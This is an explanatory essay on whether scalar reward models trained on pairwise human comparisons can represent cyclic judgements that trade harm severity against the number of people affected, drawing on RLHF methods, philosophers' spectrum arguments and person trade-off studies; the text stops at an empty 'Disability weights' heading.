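# Are learned reward models consistent when harms differ in severity and in the number of people affected?

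## Reward models, pairwise judgements and the two dimensions of harm

A reward model gives a text a score. Developers of AI systems train it on human comparisons, then use its scores to train the system or to choose among its outputs. They need such a model for tasks where nobody can write down a right answer, such as writing a poem or a polite refusal. People can usually say which of two versions they prefer, even when they could not write the better one themselves, so developers collect many such choices and fit a model that predicts them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

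*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common uses of the scores. In the simpler one, a language model writes several responses to a request and the developer's software keeps the one with the highest score. In the other, the developer trains the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Either way, the reward model's mistakes about human judgement can end up in the system's behaviour.

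Some of the comparisons are between harms, which can differ in severity (how bad the harm is for each person who suffers it) and in number (how many people suffer it). The comparison is easy when two harms differ in only one of these. Two deaths are worse than one, and a death is worse than a broken leg. When the milder harm affects more people, severity and number favour opposite answers, and a series of judgements that each look reasonable can form a cycle, in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. A model that gives every text a single number cannot represent such a cycle.

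No published experiment appears to have tested whether a reward model's preferences become circular when harms vary in both severity and the number of people affected. The relevant evidence comes from people, from language models acting as judges, and from reward models tested in other ways, and a finding about one of these may not apply to the others.

### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a prompt, x, and two responses to it, y and y′. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads both responses and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers it. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude, running from one response being much better to the other being much better, with no tie option. In practice, he says, almost everyone reduces the answer to one chosen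 response and one rejected response. This discards the strength of each annotator's preference and leaves only how often people choose one response over the other.

To build a reward model, engineers usually take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. This number is the scalar reward, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x, and higher is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

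To get from choices to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how the two hang together. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of ½, and a large gap gives the higher-scoring option a probability of nearly 1. The log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite choice) equal the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

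Huo and colleagues report that a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B gave a score of 1.23 to a short, accurate answer about what mitochondria do, and −0.92 to a long-winded, less accurate one. The difference is 2.15, and σ(2.15) is about 0.90, so if the model is right, about nine in ten annotators should pick the short answer.

Training means choosing the parameters so that the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the annotator chose y over y′, the penalty, or loss, is

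loss = −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

and the training software lowers the average of this over all comparisons. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives it as ordinary maximum likelihood. With the mitochondria scores, an annotator who chose the short answer adds a loss of 0.11. An annotator who chose the long one adds 2.26, and pulls on the two scores more than eight times as hard. Where many people answer the same question and split, the opposing pulls balance at the gap that matches the split, provided that no other comparison involves the same texts. An 80% majority corresponds to a gap of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and a 90% majority to a gap of about 2.20.

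The Bradley–Terry formula also makes an assumption about how annotators choose. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one interpretation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to that score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is a particular bell-shaped curve, this process gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Such an annotator may disagree with every other annotator but cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the totals put the responses in order.

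### Transitivity and cycles

Consistency here requires transitivity: if A is judged worse than B and B worse than C, then A must be judged worse than C. A cycle violates this because the chain of judgements returns to its start, as when A is judged worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

Lambert traces the case for a single score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms, including transitivity. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, and says that transitivity in particular can fail when the choices get complex. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model because "Humans aren't transitive." Both remarks come from teaching material and have no data attached, so they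 show that people in the field know about the problem but don't show how large it is.

### Severity and number in safety data

Annotators of safety data already make judgements that mix severity with the number of people affected. For example, in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset from Peking University, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, graded the unsafe ones as minor, moderate or severe, and collected 166,800 comparisons between responses.

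The "severity levels" also depend on the number of people affected. Minor harm covers "slight personal discomfort" and small effects on society within a limited range. Moderate harm can include the death of individuals. The definition of severe harm begins "Target groups, not an individual" and goes on to include large-scale casualties, so a single death cannot count as severe on this scale.

The examples that Ji and colleagues give for each category of harm show more plainly that the grades mix severity with the number of people affected. Under privacy, disclosing a certain amount of sensitive information, such as health records, is moderate, and a breach that leaks millions of such records is severe. The harm to each person is much the same, so the grade rises mostly because more people are affected. Under physical harm, the moderate grade covers both serious injury to a person, "even death",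 and mild physical discomfort in a group.

This matters more because annotators must also choose the safer of two responses. The instructions require a choice even when both responses have the same grade, unless the texts are highly similar. Same-grade pairs are probably common. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, reports that 72.5% of the unsafe answers were graded moderate, 13.5% minor and 14% severe. The guidelines don't specify how to weigh a death against widespread mild discomfort, so an annotator comparing the two has to decide. It is unclear how often such a stark pair occurs, since both responses answer the same prompt and will often involve the same kind of harm.

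The comparisons resemble those in *Safe RLHF* (2023), where annotators rank two responses separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. The harmlessness rankings train a second scorer, called a cost model. Its training data labels the more harmful response the "winner", so a high cost is bad, unlike a high reward.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, recommended labels for PKU-SafeRLHF, each with an analysis. Human annotators refined their own judgements after seeing these, so any pattern in the data may come partly from GPT-4.

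MRMBench, a benchmark by Huo and colleagues, tests whether a reward model's internal state carries information about harmlessness and five other qualities. It reuses the harm grades from PKU-SafeRLHF but makes them even less precise. Its description of severe harm omits the sentence about groups, and even the harder version of the test merges moderate harm with severe harm. One reward model scores 87.3% on harmlessness in that version, but it could do so without distinguishing one death from ten thousand.

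### A ladder of five harms

Real examples differ in too many ways at once to show a cycle clearly, so the ladder below is a simpler, invented case. Its percentages are also invented.

| Harm | What each person suffers | People affected | Answers that call it worse than the harm above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Death | 1 | – |
| B | Loss of a leg | 100 | 80% |
| C | A broken leg | 10,000 | 80% |
| D | A week of flu | 1 million | 80% |
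| E | An hour's headache | 100 million | 80% |

Each harm is milder than the one above it and affects 100 times as many people. At each of the four steps, 80% of answers call the milder, more widespread harm worse. The annotators also compare the two ends of the ladder directly, and here 90% of answers call A, the single death, worse than E, the headaches. The majorities then run like this:

E is worse than D, D is worse than C, C is worse than B, B is worse than A, and A is worse than E.

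By transitivity, the first four judgements imply that E is worse than A, but A is rated worse in nine out of ten answers. None of the five majority judgements looks odd by itself, since a hundredfold rise in the number of people affected can seem to outweigh a modest drop in severity, while a death still seems worse than any number of headaches.

To put the ladder before a reward model, picture five responses to one prompt, each proposing a plan whose only cost is one of the five harms. A worse harm should get a lower score. Writing r(A) for the score of the response that leads to A, and so on, the majorities require

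r(E) < r(D) < r(C) < r(B) < r(A) < r(E)

and no number is smaller than itself. Whatever scores the training arrives at, at least one majority loses.

### People, pooled data and models

The word "cyclic" can describe one person's judgements, the pooled data or the trained model, and any of these can be cyclic without the others.

A person who gives all five majority answers on the ladder has cyclic judgements, so there is no ranking of the five harms that a score could reproduce.

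Pooled data are cyclic if the majority judgements form a circle, which can happen even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three people rank a fire, a data leak and a theft from worst to mildest. The first ranks them fire, leak, theft; the second leak, theft, fire; and the third theft, fire, leak. Two of the three then rank the fire as worse than the leak, two rank the leak as worse than the theft, and two rank the theft as worse than the fire.

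Real preference data rarely show a cycle because, as Sun and colleagues point out, each response typically appears in only one comparison. N responses then yield N/2 comparisons, far fewer than anyone would need to estimate a separate score for each response. (They contrast this with a public leaderboard on which people compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times.) A cycle among individual texts requires each of them to appear at least twice, so these data can contain cycles only among kinds of harm, such as deaths and headaches, and those become visible only when someone groups the texts by kind. Training a reward model partly groups them, because the network computes scores from features that texts share. Conflicting judgements about different texts can therefore still push the same scores in opposite directions during training.

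A trained model that gives each text one fixed score ranks the texts, and if the annotators' answers are cyclic, the ranking must contradict some of them. The model's consistency therefore doesn't show whether the annotators were consistent. Other models that learn from comparisons judge two texts together, without scoring each one separately, and can also produce cycles.

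## Why judgements of severity and number can form a cycle

The ladder is invented, but philosophers have argued over similar series since the 1990s. Many still give the cyclic answers after years of thought, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Philosophers disagree about which of the judgements to give up, and every option has drawbacks.

### The spectrum argument

Philosophers call the reasoning a spectrum argument because it crosses a range of harms, from terrible to trivial, in small steps. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, credits the first one to Stuart Rachels, who devised it in 1993. Temkin's own version concerns the pain of a single person. He asks audiences whether a certain pain is worse than a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long, and whether two years of torture is worse than one extra mosquito bite a month throughout a very long life.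 He estimates that over 95% of people say the longer pain and the torture are worse. But someone who keeps giving the first answer for milder and milder pains eventually gets from the torture to the mosquito bites, and every step is a change for the worse, even though the same person judges the torture worse than the bites.

The same thing happens when the harms are spread across many people instead of one long life. Voorhoeve (2013) describes a series of rescues in *Vaulting Intuition*, a review of Temkin's 2012 book. A rescuer can cure one young person of a terminal illness, or a larger number of people of quadriplegia, or an even larger number of something slightly less bad, and so on down to a vast number of headaches. Helping the larger group seems better in each choice between adjacent options, but saving the one life seems better than curing the headaches.

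In terms of harms, the argument has four premises:

1. A slightly milder harm is worse if it affects sufficiently many more people.
2. A finite number of such steps leads from a death to a headache.
3. One death is worse than any number of headaches.
4. "Worse than" is transitive.

Premises 1 and 2 imply a chain of harms, each worse than the one before it. Premise 4 then implies that the last harm in the chain is worse than the first, so some finite number of headaches is worse than a death. This contradicts premise 3, so at least one of the four premises is false.

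Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, points out that premise 3 is stronger than the argument needs. It is enough that the headaches at the end of one particular chain are less bad than the death. On the ladder that means 100 million headaches, so nobody has to judge a trillion trillion of them. Handfield gives a chain of twelve experiences, from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, flu and migraine to many years of a mosquito bite. He thinks premise 1 is the least secure. It has to be right at all eleven steps, while the weaker form of premise 3 is a single stark comparison.

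### Adding up every headache

The simplest way out is to drop premise 3. Under full aggregation, the badness of a harm is its severity for each person multiplied by the number of people, so enough headaches outweigh a death. Total utilitarians accept this, and Handfield lists John Broome and Alastair Norcross among the critics of the idea that a grave harm could be worse than any number of mild ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of the question famous online in 2007 by asking whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. He thinks the dust specks are worse.

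Full aggregation can't produce a cycle. Each step of the ladder multiplies the number of people by 100, so the milder harm is worse in total only if severity falls by a factor of less than 100. If that holds at all four steps, severity falls by a factor of less than 100⁴, or 100 million, from top to bottom, and the 100 million headaches are worse than the death. Under full aggregation, someone who thinks the death is worse must therefore believe that severity falls by a factor of more than 100 in at least one step, and has to reverse their answer there. Perhaps losing a leg is less than a hundredth as bad as dying. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which of the original answers was mistaken.

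Temkin grants that the utilitarian is consistent but finds the view's implications unacceptable. If enough people each got one lick of a lollipop, full aggregation would justify years of unbearable agony for an innocent person, followed by a slow and lonely death. Utilitarians answer that nobody should trust an intuition about numbers that large, and Voorhoeve cites research that gives them some support, on people's tendency to undervalue saving large numbers from harm. That evidence counts against premise 3 in particular. It counts less against Handfield's weaker version, though 100 million headaches are not much easier to picture than a trillion.

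Refusing to count people also leads to inconsistent judgements. John Taurek argued in 1977 that saving five people is not better than saving one other person. *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz, 2022) shows that this view conflicts with transitivity too. For Taurek, saving Aaron is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. Yet saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone, because it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. These judgements don't form a cycle in which each option is worse than the next. But a single score per option can't represent them, because the first two require all three options to have the same score and the third requires two of the scores to differ.

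### Looking for a weak step

Someone who wants to keep both the judgement about the death and transitivity can deny premise 1 somewhere along the chain. The simplest way is to set a threshold, for example by holding that any harm at least as severe as a broken leg is worse than any number of milder harms. Philosophers call such an ordering lexical, which Knutsson defines as one where some amount of the graver harm is worse than any amount of the milder one. The ladder then has no cycle, because 10,000 broken legs are worse than a million cases of flu, or even a billion. The problem is that one broken leg must also be worse than any number of injuries just below the threshold, even though each is almost as bad.

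Christopher Knapp and Mozaffar Qizilbash treat the boundary between awful and non-awful pain as vague. As Handfield explains their proposals, some pains are borderline cases, and among those it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the next step is a change for the worse. This would explain why premise 1 looks true even though it isn't, since nobody can point to the step where it fails. Handfield has doubts about this approach because two pains can both be borderline cases of "awful" while one is definitely worse than the other.

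His own proposal is that some neighbours are incomparable, meaning neither is worse, but they are not equally bad. He imagines a man who accepts most of the trades along the chain but refuses to swap flu for a longer migraine, or the migraine for flu, even with a small cash bonus. If the man thought the two equally bad, any bonus should persuade him to swap.

One such gap is not enough. Suppose that B (the lost legs) and C (the broken legs) are incomparable and that all the other majority answers on the ladder stand. Then B is worse than A, A is worse than E, E is worse than D, and D is worse than C. By transitivity B is worse than C, so the two are comparable after all. A second gap, between D and E, splits the ladder into two separate chains. In one, B is worse than A and A is worse than E. In the other, D is worse than C. The least bad harms are then C and E, and the remaining answers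 do not rank them against each other.

This is consistent, but D now causes a problem. If a million cases of flu were worse than the death, they would also be worse than the headaches, which would close the second gap. If they were less bad than the death, the first gap would close. So the flu has to be incomparable with both the death and the headaches, even though the death is supposed to be far worse than the headaches. Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz later counted this much incomparability as a significant drawback of the approach.

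Annotators with gaps of this kind would also have trouble reporting them, because an interface that forces a choice between two responses doesn't let them record "neither is worse, and they aren't equal". If they resolve these cases by marking the harm that affects more people as worse, their recorded answers form the full cycle even though their actual judgements don't.

### Giving up transitivity

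Temkin and Rachels are willing to doubt premise 4. Rachels devotes a chapter of *Hedonic Value* (1998) to counterexamples to transitivity. Temkin used to say that such arguments show that transitivity is false. He now claims only that the premises conflict and that giving up any of them would have deeply implausible implications. He expects no consensus for years.

His account of how transitivity could fail starts from what makes an outcome good. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on the outcome itself. It is then natural to give each outcome a number, and "better than" is transitive for outcomes because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter depend on which alternative the outcome is compared with. When two pains are similar, it seems right to multiply intensity by duration.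 When people compare torture with mosquito bites, they stop multiplying and consider whether the pain would ruin a life. A scalar reward fits the Internal Aspects View, because r(x, y) stays the same whichever response y is compared with.

In *Sources of transitivity*, another paper from 2022, Muñoz argues that cycles can also arise when nothing about an outcome's value changes between comparisons. This can happen when the value has several dimensions and the rule that combines them is not addition. His example uses "ertnog", a made-up word he borrows from Handfield. One object is more ertnog than another if it is at least two inches taller or, when the heights are closer than that, if it is heavier. Take three objects that measure 11, 12 and 13 inches and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds. The first is more ertnog than the second, and the second more than the third, because in each pair the heights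 differ by only one inch and the shorter object is heavier. But the third is more ertnog than the first because it is two inches taller.

A similar rule reproduces every majority answer on the ladder. It grades the severity of the harms from 5 for death down to 1 for a headache. If two grades differ by four or more, the more severe harm is worse. Otherwise, the harm with the larger product of grade and number is worse. Neighbouring harms are compared by product, which rises from 5 for the death to 400 for the lost legs and eventually to 100 million for the headaches, so each harm is worse than the one before it. But the two ends are four grades apart, so the death is worse than the headaches. No step is vague or emotional, and a short computer program could apply the rule. Unlike the threshold, which was a fixed point on the scale, this rule depends on the distance between two severities.

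Giving up transitivity means giving up some ordinary reasoning. In Temkin's example, a buyer narrows the choice to seven cars, compares the first two, discards the loser, and finds the best car in six comparisons. Without transitivity, a discarded car might be better than the eventual winner. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, raises a more radical objection, using spectra made of combinations of good and bad experiences. An opponent of transitivity has to conclude from these that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which Nebel regards as impossible. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, distinguishes a stronger and a weaker reading of Temkin's comparative view and argues that the view gives very limited support to intransitivity. In the 2014 paper, Handfield had already argued that accepting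 incomparability in response to the spectrum argument does less damage than giving up transitivity.

### The money pump

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is that somebody could make money from them. For example, an official might hold all five majority views and have a plan that will lead to E, the headaches. A consultant offers to change the plan, for a small fee, so that it leads to D instead. The official thinks E is worse than D, and pays. For the same reason, the official pays again to move from D to C, from C to B, and from B to A. But the official also thinks A, the death, is worse than E, and so pays a fifth time to return to the headaches.

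Temkin and Rachels both answer that a sensible person would stop paying. In the passages that Handfield quotes, Temkin says the pump shows at most that keeping such preferences and repeatedly acting on them is irrational. Rachels compares the payments to putting "dollar bills down the garbage disposal". He thinks that anyone who gives up transitivity should also stop assuming that a rational person always acts on a preference for what is better.

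Handfield finds this inadequate because it doesn't explain what the person should do instead. If all the options are available at once, with no fees and no sequence of trades, someone with cyclic preferences will find that every option is worse than some other. By those preferences, every choice is equally defensible, so the person might as well pick at random and could end up with the month of torture. Choosing that way is plainly irrational, and a resolution to avoid wasting money doesn't prevent it.

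The man with gaps in his ranking does better. He can keep what he has unless the alternative is strictly better, a rule Handfield takes from the economist Michael Mandler. This rule explains why he refuses to swap flu for migraine or migraine for flu, and it protects him from a range of money pumps.

Voorhoeve agrees with Temkin that being open to exploitation doesn't by itself make someone irrational. He thinks transitivity matters because it prevents dead ends, where every available option is worse than another available option. This seems a better argument than the money pump, because a dead end can arise with only three options, while a money pump requires a patient trader and a victim who never looks ahead.

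### Harms too mild to count

Many of the philosophers who give the cyclic answers do so because they hold a view called limited aggregation. Under this view, harms to many people can add up against one person's harm only if they are close enough to it in severity. For example, broken legs might count against a death, but headaches never do. Voorhoeve knew of one survey relevant to how common the view is outside philosophy, and only a minority in it endorsed both halves of the view.

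He gives an exact version, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone who stands to suffer a harm has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more the help would benefit the person and the worse off the person would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The rescuer should then satisfy the largest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

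Voorhoeve bases this on two ways of giving everyone's well-being equal value. One is to add up claims, so that a thousand equal claims matter a thousand times as much as one. The other is to consider what is at stake for each person in turn and give priority to the strongest individual claim. Aggregate Relevant Claims is a compromise in which the rescuer adds up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

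To apply it to the ladder, suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at most two rungs below the strongest competing claim, and that the rescuer can prevent only one of the harms in each choice.

| Harms on offer | Harm to prevent |
|---|---|
| Any two neighbours | The milder, more widespread one |
| A and E | A |
| C, D and E | E |
| B, C, D and E | D |
| All five | C |

The first two rows show the cycle. The other three show that the rule still gives an answer when there are more options, and that the answer depends on which other options are available. When the death is an option, the rule excludes flu and headaches, and the broken legs have the largest total of the remaining options.

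Voorhoeve denies that this violates transitivity. He argues that leaving headaches untreated when their sufferers' claims are relevant is a different outcome from leaving them untreated when those claims are irrelevant. If each outcome's description includes whether the claims are relevant, the judgements form a transitive ranking. Temkin objected in his book that this gives up the main attraction of transitivity, which is that one can find the best option by comparing pairs without knowing what else is available. Voorhoeve replies that comparing pairs in this way is only a convenience, and that his account still leaves at least one permissible option in every choice.

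Whoever is right about that, preference data would not include the labels. Each pairwise comparison offers only two options, so an annotator who applied Voorhoeve's rule perfectly would give all five majority answers on the ladder. The text that describes the headaches is the same whether the other response leads to flu or to a death, so a reward model that scores one text at a time cannot detect the difference that, for Voorhoeve, removes the cycle.

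Answers could also depend on whether the question asks which outcome is worse or which one to prevent. Frances Kamm, whom Voorhoeve discusses, thinks that preventing billions of slight impairments instead of saving a dying person would disrespect someone with so much more at stake. That is a reason to save the person, but it doesn't imply that the death is the worse outcome. Someone who agrees with her might call the impairments worse and still choose to prevent the death.

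Patrick Tomlin has pointed out that limited aggregation has its own problem when groups contain a mixture of harms. Under the two-rung rule, 100 million headaches count against 10,000 broken legs and outweigh them. If one death is added to each side, the headaches become irrelevant because they are too far below a death, while the broken legs, two rungs below a death, still count. The verdict flips, although the same harm was added to both sides. A defender could cancel the two deaths before checking for relevance, but would then need a general rule for which claims cancel.

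Joe Horton's objection concerns risk. A pill might cure an hour's headache but have a one in 100 million chance of killing the person who takes it. Many people would take it, and giving it to one willing person seems fine. But if 100 million people take it, the expected result is one death in exchange for curing 100 million headaches, a trade that limited aggregation forbids. One reply is to look at each person's prospects in advance. On this view, nobody has a strong complaint because nobody faces more than a minute risk. But the view then permits a death as long as nobody knows beforehand who will die, which many people will find hard to accept.

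### Similar severities

The defences of cyclic judgement all assume that the intuitions behind it deserve some trust. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*, Voorhoeve (2008) offers a psychological explanation that would undermine the intuitions about Temkin and Rachels's series of pains. The explanation is that people use a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two options are alike in one respect and different in another, people focus on the difference and give too little weight to the respect in which the options are alike.

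Neighbouring pains in the series have similar intensities but very different durations, so duration determines which seems worse. The first and last pains differ in both respects. Voorhoeve says studies of how people evaluate painful episodes suggest that in this comparison people focus mainly on intensity and give surprisingly little weight to duration. Duration therefore matters less here than in the comparisons between neighbours, which is enough to produce a cycle. Voorhoeve claims that at least one of the judgements is suspect, but doesn't claim to know which one is mistaken.

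In reply, Temkin asked whether Voorhoeve would prefer four years of pain at an intensity of −596 to two years at −597, which he surely would not. But Voorhoeve points out that if each step is that small and doubles the duration, the series ends with a mild pain that lasts longer than the age of the universe. A series that fits into a human life needs bigger drops in intensity, and then it is less obvious that the longer pain is worse at every step.

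Population size limits the ladder in the same way. With about eight billion people in the world, a ladder that starts from one death has room for only four steps if each step multiplies the number of people by a hundred. With so few steps, neighbouring harms, such as a death and the loss of a leg, are not very similar, so the shortcut explains less here than it does for a finely graded series of pains. A ladder of twenty steps would have neighbouring harms that are alike, but the number of people could only about triple at each step, and it is much less clear that tripling the number always outweighs the drop in severity. The evidence for the shortcut also concerns the intensity and duration of pain, so applying it to severity and numbers of people is an extrapolation.

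If it does apply, it predicts the same answers on the ladder as limited aggregation does. So a developer who finds a cycle in preference data can't tell from the choices alone whether the annotators overlooked a difference in severity or acted on a moral principle, and those causes would need different remedies.

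## What people answer when severity is traded against numbers

A health service with a fixed budget may have to choose between curing a few people of something terrible and curing many people of something milder. Health economists use a standard question, called the person trade-off, to find out what the public thinks of such choices. In one version, from *Trading people versus trading time* (Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues, 2005), interviewers asked people in and around a small Midwestern city how many patients would have to be cured of moderate leg pain for that to be as good as curing 100 patients of severe shortness of breath. An answer of 500 implies that the respondent considers the shortness of breath five times as bad for each person, provided that they multiply severity by number, as full aggregation requires.

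If people multiply severity by the number affected, their answers to different questions should be consistent. Someone who thinks curing one person of condition A is as good as curing 10 of B, and curing one person of B is as good as curing 10 of C, should think curing one person of A is as good as curing 100 of C. Economists call this requirement multiplicative transitivity, and people nearly always violate it.

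### Ratios that do not multiply

Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade‐off responses*, asked 44 master's students a person trade-off question about all ten pairs of five health states, four chronic and one fatal. The students also ranked the states by severity and valued each one using the time trade-off, which asks how many years of life it would be worth giving up to be free of a condition. The analysis included only the 39 students who were willing to make trades and whose rankings agreed with the values they gave.

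None of the 39 students met even a minimum standard of multiplicative transitivity. They did no better when the conditions were similar in severity or when the reference point was not preventing a death, so the inconsistency was not limited to comparisons between a mild condition and death. Twenty-two of the students also answered a second questionnaire, in which the reference group was 100 people instead of 10, and their answers were no more consistent.

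Peter Ubel and colleagues found in 1996 that when people compare the mildest condition directly with the gravest, their answers are less extreme than their two smaller comparisons imply. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, found the same in an experiment with 20 people, most of them students. In one task, participants judged how many times as bad one condition was as another. On average, they judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 times as bad as full blindness, and full blindness to be 0.174 times as bad as being both blind and deaf. Multiplying these implies that blindness in one eye is 0.024 times as bad as being both blind and deaf, but when participants compared the two directly, the figure was 0.106, more than four times as high. Their person trade-off answers were inconsistent in the same direction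 and to a similar degree.

The annotators also fail this test. Their answers to the ladder's four steps together imply that fewer than 100 million headaches would balance one death, but when they compare the two directly, even 100 million are not enough. They give the mildest harm less weight in the direct comparison than their answers to the smaller steps imply, whereas participants in the experiments gave it more.

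These studies are good evidence that people contradict themselves over severity and numbers, but they don't show the pattern that the spectrum argument relies on. The choice of conditions may be one reason. Blindness in one eye is a serious loss, so a believer in limited aggregation could count it against blindness and deafness. The view makes a difference only when the milder harm is something like a headache.

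It is also hard for these studies to record the answers of people who refuse to trade, because someone who thinks that no number of headaches could equal a death has nothing to write in the blank. Schwarzinger and colleagues analysed only students who were willing to trade, and Damschroder and colleagues excluded two of their 75 participants for protesting against the questions. One said that the conditions could never be made equal, and the other called the person trade-off questions "disgusting". One would expect people like these to give the ladder's answers, but there were few of them, and leaving them out doesn't explain why everyone else erred in the other direction.

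The form of the answer may matter too. A person trade-off asks for a number, and people who start from a reference group of 10 may be reluctant to write down anything in the millions. An annotator who compares two responses only has to pick one. I would therefore not expect

 the same reluctance to show up in pairwise data.

### Fairness and insufficient adjustment

Some economists think that concern for fairness explains why people's answers don't multiply as they should. A respondent may want every patient to have an equal chance of treatment whatever the condition, or may want to treat the worst-off first. Either principle makes the exact difference in severity less important, so answers to different questions come out much alike. *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments* (Baron and Ubel, 2002) describes the extreme case of a person who answers "half" to every question.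 If B is half as bad as C, and C is half as bad as D, then B should be a quarter as bad as D, but this person says "half" again.

People do mention fairness. Damschroder and colleagues asked 64 participants to think aloud. In the group that chose between saving previously healthy patients and saving patients with paraplegia, 68% brought up considerations other than getting the most benefit, such as avoiding discrimination, compared with 5% in the time trade-off. These considerations were less common when the choice involved curing a condition instead of only saving lives.

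Baron and Ubel found a related pattern among 114 online participants. Some answers implied that the gap between death and blindness is as large as the gap between death and normal health, although blindness is worse than normal health. A follow-up experiment indicated that people do consider the two gaps equal. This is easy to defend as a view about whose life to save, but it doesn't fit a scale that gives each health state one number. Blindness and normal health would need the same number when compared with death and different numbers when compared with each other.

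Fairness can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants who judged how many times as bad one condition was as another weren't allocating treatment, and their ratios were inconsistent too. Baron and colleagues also placed some person trade-off questions directly after the matching questions about badness. Most participants were willing to answer both the same way, but their ratios became no more consistent. Baron and colleagues think people start from one condition and adjust too little for how the others differ from it.

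In the same experiment, answers did not differ significantly between questions about the good of curing people and questions about the harm of leaving them uncured. This mildly supports applying the findings to judgements of harm, although an experiment with 20 participants could easily miss a modest effect.

Many people revise their answers when someone points out the conflict. In a second experiment, interviewers showed 22 participants where their ratios were inconsistent and asked whether they could make the ratios consistent while still expressing their true opinions. Nearly all thought the request was reasonable, though some didn't manage to do it. On a logarithmic measure where zero means perfect consistency, the average inconsistency of the person trade-off answers fell from 1.06 to 0.46.

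The interviewers had also told participants that inconsistent answers would cause problems for a health insurer, so some of the improvement may have been politeness. A third experiment, with 60 students, makes it less likely that politeness explains all of it. Training on one type of question also improved consistency on a type it hadn't covered, while an untrained control group didn't improve. This fits the idea that people have a rough internal scale of severity and that the questions distort it.

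### When a failed ratio is a cycle

A person can fail multiplicative transitivity without having cyclic judgements. Suppose someone scores a group of patients by counting them and then adding 20 points to the total if the group has illness A, 10 if it has B, and nothing if it has C. A group of 10 people with A, a group of 20 with B, and a group of 30 with C each score 30. A group of 10 people with B and a group of 20 with C each score 20.

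This person says that 10 cases of A equal 20 of B, and that 10 cases of B equal 20 of C. Multiplying these ratios implies that 10 cases of A equal 40 of C, but the person says 30, which is too small, as direct answers were in the experiments. Yet every group has a score, so the judgements form a ranking and a scalar reward could reproduce all of them.

The rule is odd as ethics, but people may follow something like it. Baron and Ubel cite work by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum and colleagues, who found that people asked for the ratio of two quantities often answer based on the difference between them.

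A cycle appears if the person also believes that the ratios hold for groups of any size. Then 20 cases of B are as bad as 40 of C, so by the smaller steps, 10 cases of A are also as bad as 40 of C. In the direct comparison, they are as bad as only 30. Together, these ratios imply that 10 cases of A are worse than 19 of B, 19 of B are worse than 35 of C, and 35 of C are worse than 10 of A. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the ladder's, but a scalar reward can't represent it either.

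Baron and colleagues kept the reference group at 10 people in these questions, so participants never said how many cases of C would equal 20 of B. Their answers show that the ratios are inconsistent, but the experiment didn't include the comparisons needed to tell whether the same people would have circular preferences.

In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, a study of how members of the public prioritise patients of different ages, Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003) distinguish failures of cardinal transitivity from failures of ordinal transitivity. Cardinal transitivity requires the exact numbers to be consistent with each other, as in the multiplication test. Ordinal transitivity requires only a consistent order of priority. For example, someone who prioritises a child over a young adult, and a young adult over a pensioner, should prioritise the child over the pensioner.

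Very few responses satisfied the cardinal condition. Some respondents also failed the ordinal condition, and when Dolan and Tsuchiya excluded them, cardinal transitivity held on average among the rest. An average can satisfy the condition even when almost no individual does, because answers that are too high can offset answers that are too low. The result gives some support to using pooled numbers, but not to trusting any one person's. It also concerns age rather than severity, for which Baron and colleagues found a systematic error that averaging wouldn't remove.

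There is little evidence on outright reversals. *A person trade-off study to estimate age-related weights for health gains*, which had 2,500 participants, reports that few earlier studies on age and health tested transitivity.

### Disability weights

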